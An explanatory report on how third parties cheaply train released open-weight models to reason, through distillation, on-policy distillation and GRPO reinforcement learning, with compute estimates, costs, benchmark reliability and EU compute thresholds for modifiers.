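# Cheap reasoning training on released AI models and the compute thresholds for those who modify them

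## What would it mean to gate reasoning training on a model that is already public?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and train further, because its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input, are public. Since early 2025, many people outside the large laboratories have made such models better at mathematics, science questions and programming, often for tens to thousands of dollars. Some laws and official guidelines make these modifiers answerable for the result, but only if the modification used more computation than a set threshold. Whether such a threshold constrains cheap training runs depends partly on how the computation is counted and partly on what "gating" means for a model that is already public.

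### How a released model comes about

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

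Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, with much less computation than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers until it produces similar ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model generates its own outputs, and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Developers can use human preferences to determine which outputs are good. For mathematics and code, they can check answers automatically instead, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

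Anyone with a model's weights and some chips can add another round of post-training without the original developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since their developers keep the training data and pipeline private. This hardly matters to someone modifying the model, because further training doesn't require the original data or pipeline.

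A developer also cannot close a model once it is open, though it can open a closed one later. According to Tse and colleagues, releasing a model means giving up the ability to gate access, monitor use or roll the release back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, based on a 2025 estimate.

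### What a reasoning model does differently

An ordinary chat model starts answering immediately. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, the reasoning trace (often called a "chain of thought"), and then answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The ordinary model answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer line by line, although sugar is white. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the two that fit the clues badly, and answers "coffee bean".

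Writing out a reasoning trace helps partly because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A longer trace means more computation on the problem, and later steps can build on earlier ones because they remain in the text. Some traces drift off the problem or repeat themselves without helping. But the tendency to write useful traces is stored in the weights, so a third party can train it into a released model.

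There are two ways to train a released model to reason with little compute. One is distillation, in which the modifier collects worked solutions from a stronger model (the teacher) and trains the released model (the student) to reproduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the modifier gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This needs no teacher, but generating the attempts takes much of the computing time.

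Several kinds of people do reasoning training on public models. Academic groups want to know how it works and publish their models along with their papers. Start-ups want a product or a reputation. Hobbyists do it because they can, and Open-RS1, a small reasoning model included in several comparisons, has just two named authors. Commercially, the largest group is probably companies that adapt a model to their own field. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the European rules, describes the typical modifier as someone who specialises a model for a sector or function before building it into their own system.

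How cheap reasoning training is depends on the size of the model. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise even to run, let alone to fine-tune, so a hobbyist can afford to train a small model but not the largest one available.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, sets out the two common ways to estimate this number in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent.

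One estimate starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training, counting a token again each time the model goes over it. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about four more. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

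6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, P should be the number of parameters active per token.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the chips actually reach. Another of the annex's examples is a model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation that gives

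(370,000 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

(The annex lists 6.5 because of rounding.) The model in the second example is the smaller of the two but took almost nine times as much compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much training a model has had.

The two estimates should roughly agree for ordinary pre-training and for fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, but they can differ for reinforcement learning. The 6·P·D formula covers only the tokens on which the model trains, while the hardware formula covers everything the chips do, including generating attempts that the modifier later discards. Chips also run well below their usual utilisation while a model is generating text, so assuming 50 per cent throughout will overestimate the total.

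### What the test scores mean

Most claims about cheap reasoning training rest on a few tests, especially the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong American secondary-school students. AIME has two exams a year, each with 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it, but the program checks only the final number and gives full credit even when bad reasoning happens to produce the correct one. Researchers usually combine a year's two exams. *VAR-MATH* (2025), for example, lists 30 questions each for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One question is then worth about 3.3 points out of 100.

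That measure is coarse, and the same model also gets a different score each time it takes the test, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) has a table of repeated runs in which the same model's scores on AIME 2024 range from 60 to 80, a difference of six questions. By my calculation, the first 25 runs in that table have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Many papers report only a single score, with no standard deviation.

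If a model scores five points higher after a cheap training run, but was tested only once before and once after, the training may therefore have had no effect. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft, warns that comparisons based on a single evaluation run easily mislead, and that even two sets of five runs can give different results.

Scores vary less on larger tests. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the spread in scores for a number of small models, many made by third parties. It is roughly 3 to 7 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points or less on MATH500. Two other common tests are AMC 2023, which has 40 questions from an easier American contest, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics.

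AIME no longer measures the abilities of frontier models. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder contest. AIME is still useful for small models, which have room to improve on it.

### Permission, duties at release, liability

A rule about modified models can act at three different moments, and the word "gate" tends to blur them.

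A gate can require modifiers to get permission before they start training. This is at least practicable when a model stays on its developer's servers, since the developer sees every fine-tuning job. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) includes an option of this kind, under which the original developer must prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do this, because modifiers don't need its servers. A state could still forbid unlicensed training, but to enforce the ban it would have to detect jobs that may need only a few rented chips.

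A rule can also apply at release, when the modifier offers the new model to others. It might require documentation, safety tests or a notice to a regulator. The training itself stays unrestricted, and a modifier who keeps the model private may have no duties. Release is easier to observe than training because a regulator can find any model that the public can find. EU law mostly applies at this point. Its duties fall on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the market under their own name. Even for the most capable models, the European Commission asks for notification, not a licence. Such duties gate release only weakly, by making it more expensive or more visible, though a group that expects to document its data may well choose that data more carefully.

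Finally, a rule can apply after harm has occurred, by making the modifier pay for the damage or holding them responsible in some other way. The amount of compute used for the modification need not matter in that case, since a court can examine what the modifier did and what resulted. The difficulty is finding the modifier. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot trace particular misuse back to its source, and a modified copy may be passed between many people before someone uses it to cause harm. The Commission's guidelines leave liability law unchanged.

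The best-known threshold for modifiers comes from the same guidelines. A downstream modifier is someone who changes a released model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. As an indicative test, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the law on them.

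For the billion-parameter model in the hardware example, a third of the training compute is about 123,000 chip-hours at the same utilisation. A group renting eight H100s would have to run them continuously for about 21 months to reach that threshold, and a one-day run would use about 0.16 per cent of it. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. So it is an open question whether a threshold this high can gate cheap reasoning training at any of the three moments, and whether the Commission meant it to.

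## How does training on another model's reasoning traces work, and what does it cost?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made distillation popular in January 2025 when it released a reasoning model called R1 and six smaller models that it had trained on R1's solutions. The six started out as open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, so DeepSeek was a downstream modifier too.

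### Building the training set

The modifier first needs problems. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe every step of a small example in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science olympiad questions and questions from old Stanford doctoral exams in probability.

Muennighoff and colleagues then sent each question to the teacher, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, and saved its reasoning trace and answer.

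The group filtered the 59,029 examples down to 1,000. They first dropped failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They then gave each question to two ordinary Qwen models and removed those that either could solve, which left 24,496. Finally, they sorted the questions by topic and sampled across 50 topics, favouring questions with long traces because length suggests a hard problem.

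Many modifiers also filter for correctness. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Muennighoff and colleagues didn't require correct answers, and their automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the final thousand as correct. Their student model still improved a great deal, so it probably learned more from how the teacher worked than from its answers.

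A modifier can even train a model without a separate teacher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes an older and simpler method in which the developer samples many solutions from a model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the same model on them. This only works on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

### Imitating the teacher token by token

Training on the finished examples is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the problem and the trace up to some point, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the teacher's actual tokens:

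L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer, and θ stands for the student's weights. The teacher's next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

A competent student model can predict most of a mathematical solution, usually including the next symbol in a line of algebra. The large losses come where the student would have written something different from the teacher. For example, the teacher may write "Wait" and recheck a step where the student would have given its answer.

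A small number of examples can change how a model answers, partly because each example gives the model many tokens to learn from. DeepSeek's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, so a thousand of that length contain about 6 million tokens, each of which contributes to the loss. The examples also repeat the same habits, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, so the student doesn't have to learn a thousand unrelated things.

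The style of the solutions matters a lot. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on two datasets. The model scored 16.5 on AIME 2024 before fine-tuning, 6.5 after training on 100,000 problems with conventional worked solutions, and 57.1 after training on 817 hard problems with long solutions full of checking. When they used the same 500 problems and varied only the quality of the solutions, the best solutions beat the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500.

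Training on 500 hard problems gave a score 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than training on 500 easy ones. This comparison is less convincing because the hard problems came from past AIME exams, so the student model may have benefited from familiarity with the contest.

Both groups think that the student already has most of what it needs from pre-training and that the traces bring it out. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0 on AIME 2024. The older model was pre-trained on less high-quality mathematical data, which fits the hypothesis, although the two models may differ in other ways. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and infers from s1's success that reasoning is latent in the pre-trained weights. The success of a small dataset is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, and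 showing whether such training ever adds new ability would take a different kind of evidence.

### The results of early 2025

Within weeks of R1's release, several groups had trained 32-billion-parameter models on reasoning traces. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were each trained on about 17,000 examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) worked out recipes for larger datasets in *OpenThoughts*. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, started a project called Open-R1 to reproduce R1's training in public.

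| Model or dataset | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | – | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | 16.5 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | – | 63.3 | 93.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | – | 43.3 | 82.4 |
| s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
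| LIMO | Several, including DeepSeek-R1 | 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 94.8 |

The OpenThoughts-114k row comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained their own student on that dataset for comparison.

The gains in s1 and LIMO are less comparable than they look because the two papers tested their models differently. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but s1 measured its starting score on AIME 2024 as 26.7 and LIMO measured it as 16.5. s1 had the model answer each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, while LIMO averaged over 16 answers generated with some randomness. The difference between s1's gain of 23 points and LIMO's gain of 41 may therefore be due as much to the testing as to the data. Run-to-run variation on this test is still much too small to explain either gain.

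Muennighoff and colleagues also raised s1's AIME score by two questions out of 30, to 56.7%, without further training. They used budget forcing, in which the software blocks the end marker when the model is about to finish its trace and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and may find a mistake.

The evidence that more data helps is mixed. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, the student scored 53.3 on AIME 2024, against 50.0 for the selected thousand under the same conditions. Their 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, too wide to show which dataset is better. On MATH500, a much larger test, the two students scored almost the same, at 92.8 and 93.0. A random thousand did worse than the selected thousand on both tests. The student that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, well above the 63.3 of the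 best student in the table with a smaller dataset. It had no such lead on MATH500, where it scored 94.3 and the student trained on LIMO's 817 examples scored 94.8.

Distillation can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training data. In tests by Ye and colleagues, training on OpenThoughts-114k lowered the student's GPQA score from 48.0 to 42.9 and its score on elementary mathematics in Chinese from 56.7 to 39.0. Ye and colleagues were promoting a rival dataset, so an independent replication would be useful.

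These models are now old, and mathematics scores proved to be poor predictors of performance on other kinds of work. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested two small distilled models on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.5 per cent, and OpenThinker3-7B, from the OpenThoughts project, 0.6 per cent. A model of similar size trained for software tasks averaged only 3.0 per cent, so size accounts for some of the failure. But that model scored about 15 per cent on individual benchmarks where the two distilled models scored close to zero.

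### What a training run costs

Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At that price, the s1 training run would have cost about $14. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, which would have cost just under $800.

The $14 does not cover most of the project's work. Muennighoff and colleagues first had to get 59,000 solutions from Gemini, run two other models on the questions, and have Anthropic's Claude grade the attempts. They also trained several student models on selections of data that proved worse, to find out which selection worked. But they published the dataset, so others can skip these steps and pay only for the fine-tuning.

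DeepSeek's dataset was more expensive, taking 5,000 H800-hours to create, or $10,000 by the company's accounting. It has 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained its students on them two or three times over. By the 6·P·D formula, at 50 per cent utilisation, training the 32-billion-parameter student would take between 900 and 1,400 H100-hours and cost about $1,900 to $2,800. That estimate may be too low. At the speed of s1's larger run, almost 7 chip-hours per thousand examples, the cost would be closer to $11,000. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, would cost about a twentieth as much by either estimate.

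### Letting the teacher grade the student's own attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If it makes an early error of a kind that the teacher never makes, the training data contains no examples of how to recover, and errors can accumulate over a long trace.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts. ("On-policy" means that a model trains on its own output.) The teacher reads each attempt and grades every token according to how likely it would have been to write that token itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American start-up published in October 2025, uses this penalty for each token:

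log π_student(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) − log π_teacher(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Each π is the probability that a model gives to the next token after the text so far. If the student and the teacher both give a token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is about 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. The average penalty over the student's attempts is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it reaches zero when the two models behave identically.

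In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and fails to account for melting. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because the teacher would also have been likely to produce it after that reasoning. Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer would only have marked the whole attempt as a failure.

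Thinking Machines Lab measured the savings on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts from a later OpenThoughts dataset first brought the model to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent. The company estimates that reaching 70 per cent by ordinary distillation would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much additional compute. The lower figure assumes that the dataset already exists, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate it.

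Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated the 2-million-prompt comparison behind the headline ratio from the earlier part of the training curve, and nobody actually ran it. The ratio also covers only the last ten points. With the initial 400,000 prompts added to both sides, the full route from base model to 70 per cent is only about 3.4 to 4.4 times cheaper. That route is still cheap in absolute terms, at roughly 300 H100-hours with the existing dataset and 50 per cent utilisation, or $600 at $2 an hour. The actual cost would probably be higher because chips are less efficient while a model is generating text.

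Thinking Machines Lab quotes measurements by Alibaba's Qwen team that compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. After ordinary distillation, the team's model scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and used 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 and used 1,800 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000 and on-policy distillation about $3,600.

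Thinking Machines Lab also ran a more direct test. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. But the teacher existed only because someone had already done the reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures how much compute it takes to copy a way of solving problems after another model has found it.

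*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning, using a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Each update takes slightly more compute than in plain reinforcement learning, because the teacher is larger than the student and has to process every attempt. But the student soon picked up the teacher's shorter reasoning, and after the initial phase each step took less time than with plain reinforcement learning. The savings would presumably shrink with a teacher whose reasoning is longer.

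*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines how the method fails and proposes a fix. According to the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), which summarises the paper, grading token by token is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

Modifiers can also use the method for purposes other than raising scores. In July 2026, LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) described a run on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The run taught a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reason more briefly with about the same performance, which makes the model cheaper to use but no better at hard problems. Large developers also use the method. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Nvidia trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teacher models.

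### What a modifier needs

The modifier needs a good teacher above all. Each student in the table of early results scored below its strongest teacher on AIME 2024. Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 50.0, and reached 43.3. Bespoke-32B learned from R1, which scores 79.8, and reached 63.3 with the same number of examples. The two projects may have differed in other ways, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that Muennighoff and colleagues also switched to R1 for their improved follow-up, s1.1. A larger teacher isn't always better, though. Thinking Machines Lab got slightly better results with an 8-billion-parameter teacher than with one four times as large.

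The student model also has to be capable. DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same data, and their AIME 2024 scores rose with size from 28.9 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 55.5 at 7 billion and 72.6 at 32 billion. Size wasn't the only factor, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

Finally, the modifier needs the teacher model's outputs. For ordinary distillation, a file of traces is enough, and several groups have published theirs for free. Anyone with enough hardware can also generate new traces from an open-weight reasoning model such as R1. Developers of closed models can try to hide their traces or forbid their use, but this doesn't affect traces that are already public.

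On-policy distillation has stricter requirements. The teacher must assign probabilities to text the student wrote, so a commercial service that returns only finished answers can't be used. In the simple version, the two models must also split text into tokens the same way. An open-weight teacher from the same family as the student meets both conditions, and the Qwen family alone includes many such pairs.

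These costs don't include training the teacher model. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1 at $294,000, which includes the $10,000 for the dataset but not the pre-training of the base model. Someone who distils from R1 pays none of this, and whether a compute threshold should count the teacher's training is a separate question.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

A modifier might instead train a small model directly with reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used to improve R1's reasoning, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and training ran for more than 10,000 steps. That comes to over 5 million attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long.

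| Training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation gave better results on every test, with a gap of more than seven questions out of 30 on AIME 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that small models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists as a lesson of the field that distillation often beats direct reinforcement learning on small models.

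For someone who already has R1, this is a good reason to distil first. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because R1's ability came from reinforcement learning on a far larger model, and the distilled student benefited from that without any reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek also tested only one reinforcement learning recipe at this size. A modifier can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning could substantially improve its six distilled models, but left that experiment to other researchers.

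## How does small-scale reinforcement learning improve a released model, and what does it cost?

Within weeks of R1's release, several groups had tried reinforcement learning on small released models. The cheapest published runs cost less than $50. Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, or a close variant of it.

### Grading each answer against its group

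For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, called rollouts, and the checking program gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

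Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65.

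If all 8 answers are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group, although generating it takes as much computing time as any other.

This makes the choice of problems important. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of groups of 8 answers contain a correct one, and the rest are wasted. At a success rate of 50 per cent, over 99 per cent of groups are useful. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Other modifiers discard problems in advance if the starting model always or never solves them.

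GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model reasons well for two pages and makes a mistake in the last line, training discourages all of the reasoning. GRPO compensates for this by averaging over many rollouts.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves a lot of memory.

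### Keeping each update small

Generating text and adjusting weights are separate jobs, and it is efficient to generate many rollouts at once. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch. By the last batch the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote the rollouts, so they were no longer a fair sample of its behaviour. The full GRPO objective therefore limits how far any one rollout can move the model:

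J = (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of rollout i under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, training stops reinforcing a correct rollout once it is 20 per cent more likely than when it was generated, and stops suppressing a wrong one once it is 20 per cent less likely. Many implementations apply the same limit to each token rather than the whole rollout.

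DeepSeek set ε to 10 in one stage of R1's training, a value so high that it barely limits updates. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower value can cut off useful updates and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

The last term is an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the starting model:

D = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

Here π_θ is the probability the current model gives a rollout, and π_ref is the probability the reference model gives it. D is zero if the two are equal and about 0.19 if the current model is twice as likely as the reference to write the rollout. DeepSeek weighted this penalty by β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a full run. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

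Generating rollouts takes most of the computing time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the main training stage of its 8-billion-parameter Cantonese reasoning model, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step. The larger version's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the 16,384-token limit and held up the rest. Checking the answers took only about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps of an earlier stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found the same bottleneck in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, even after engineers there had worked hard to speed up generation.

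### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek first applied GRPO at large scale to create R1-Zero from its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek didn't reward any particular way of reasoning, because it suspected human examples would limit what the model could find.

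DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, using over 5 million rollouts, as it also did in its test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9. When DeepSeek took the most common answer out of 16 attempts, the score was 86.7. On the hardest problems in MATH, the collection MATH500 is drawn from, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The traces also grew longer without any reward for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. After 8,200 steps DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and the score and trace length both jumped.

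R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. A small reward for staying in one language made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model again on a larger set of filtered solutions and ordinary questions, and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

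The $294,000 that DeepSeek gives as R1's training cost breaks down as follows:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. The total excludes the base model and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to try the large one.

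### Small replications from a base model

A modifier with a few thousand dollars can't afford 147,000 chip-hours, but a smaller model needs far less computation per token. In early 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how small a run could be. Their project, TinyZero, trained small base models on Countdown, a game in which players use basic arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to propose an answer, check it and revise it. A 500-million-parameter model only guessed and stopped, but models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to search, and the larger ones needed fewer steps to find an answer.

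The group also trained a model on multiplication, and it learned to split a large product into easier ones. TinyZero showed that the training method works at a very small scale, but both tasks are narrow, and the $30 didn't buy a general mathematical reasoner.

In SimpleRL, a more practical test, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had pre-trained heavily on mathematics, using only 8,000 problems from MATH with their final answers. They began the work before R1 came out and used PPO instead of GRPO. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of five questions out of 30, and from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH500.

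Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the dataset's worked solutions to the same 8,000 problems, and its AIME score fell to 3.3. In LIMO, training on conventional solutions also made a model worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't use such solutions and scores the model only on whether its own answer is right. However, part of SimpleRL's gain came from tidier output. The base model tended to mix program code into its answers but stopped doing so early in training.

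Nearly all the early replications used Qwen models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a follow-up to SimpleRL, tried the method on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral. It warns that the Qwen2.5 family may not be representative, because its base models already follow instructions and reflect on their answers. The training also produced self-checking in small models from other families, but its dynamics varied from one base model to another.

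### Starting from a distilled model

One cheaper approach is to start with a model that can already reason. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became the standard starting point. It solves enough hard problems that many groups of its answers include both right and wrong ones, and it is small enough to train on modest hardware.

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, limited themselves to four Nvidia A40 chips and 24 hours. Their Open-RS project produced three models. The A40s' memory allowed only 6 rollouts per problem, each of at most about 4,000 tokens.

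The two researchers trained Open-RS1 on 18,615 mathematics problems. Its score on AMC 2023 rose from 63 to 70 within 100 steps, but after 200 steps it fell below 60, and the model started producing unreadable text and languages other than English. Many of the problems were too hard to solve within the length limit. An attempt that is cut off at the limit gets no reward even if its reasoning was sound, so the model gets little useful feedback on the problems that need the longest reasoning.

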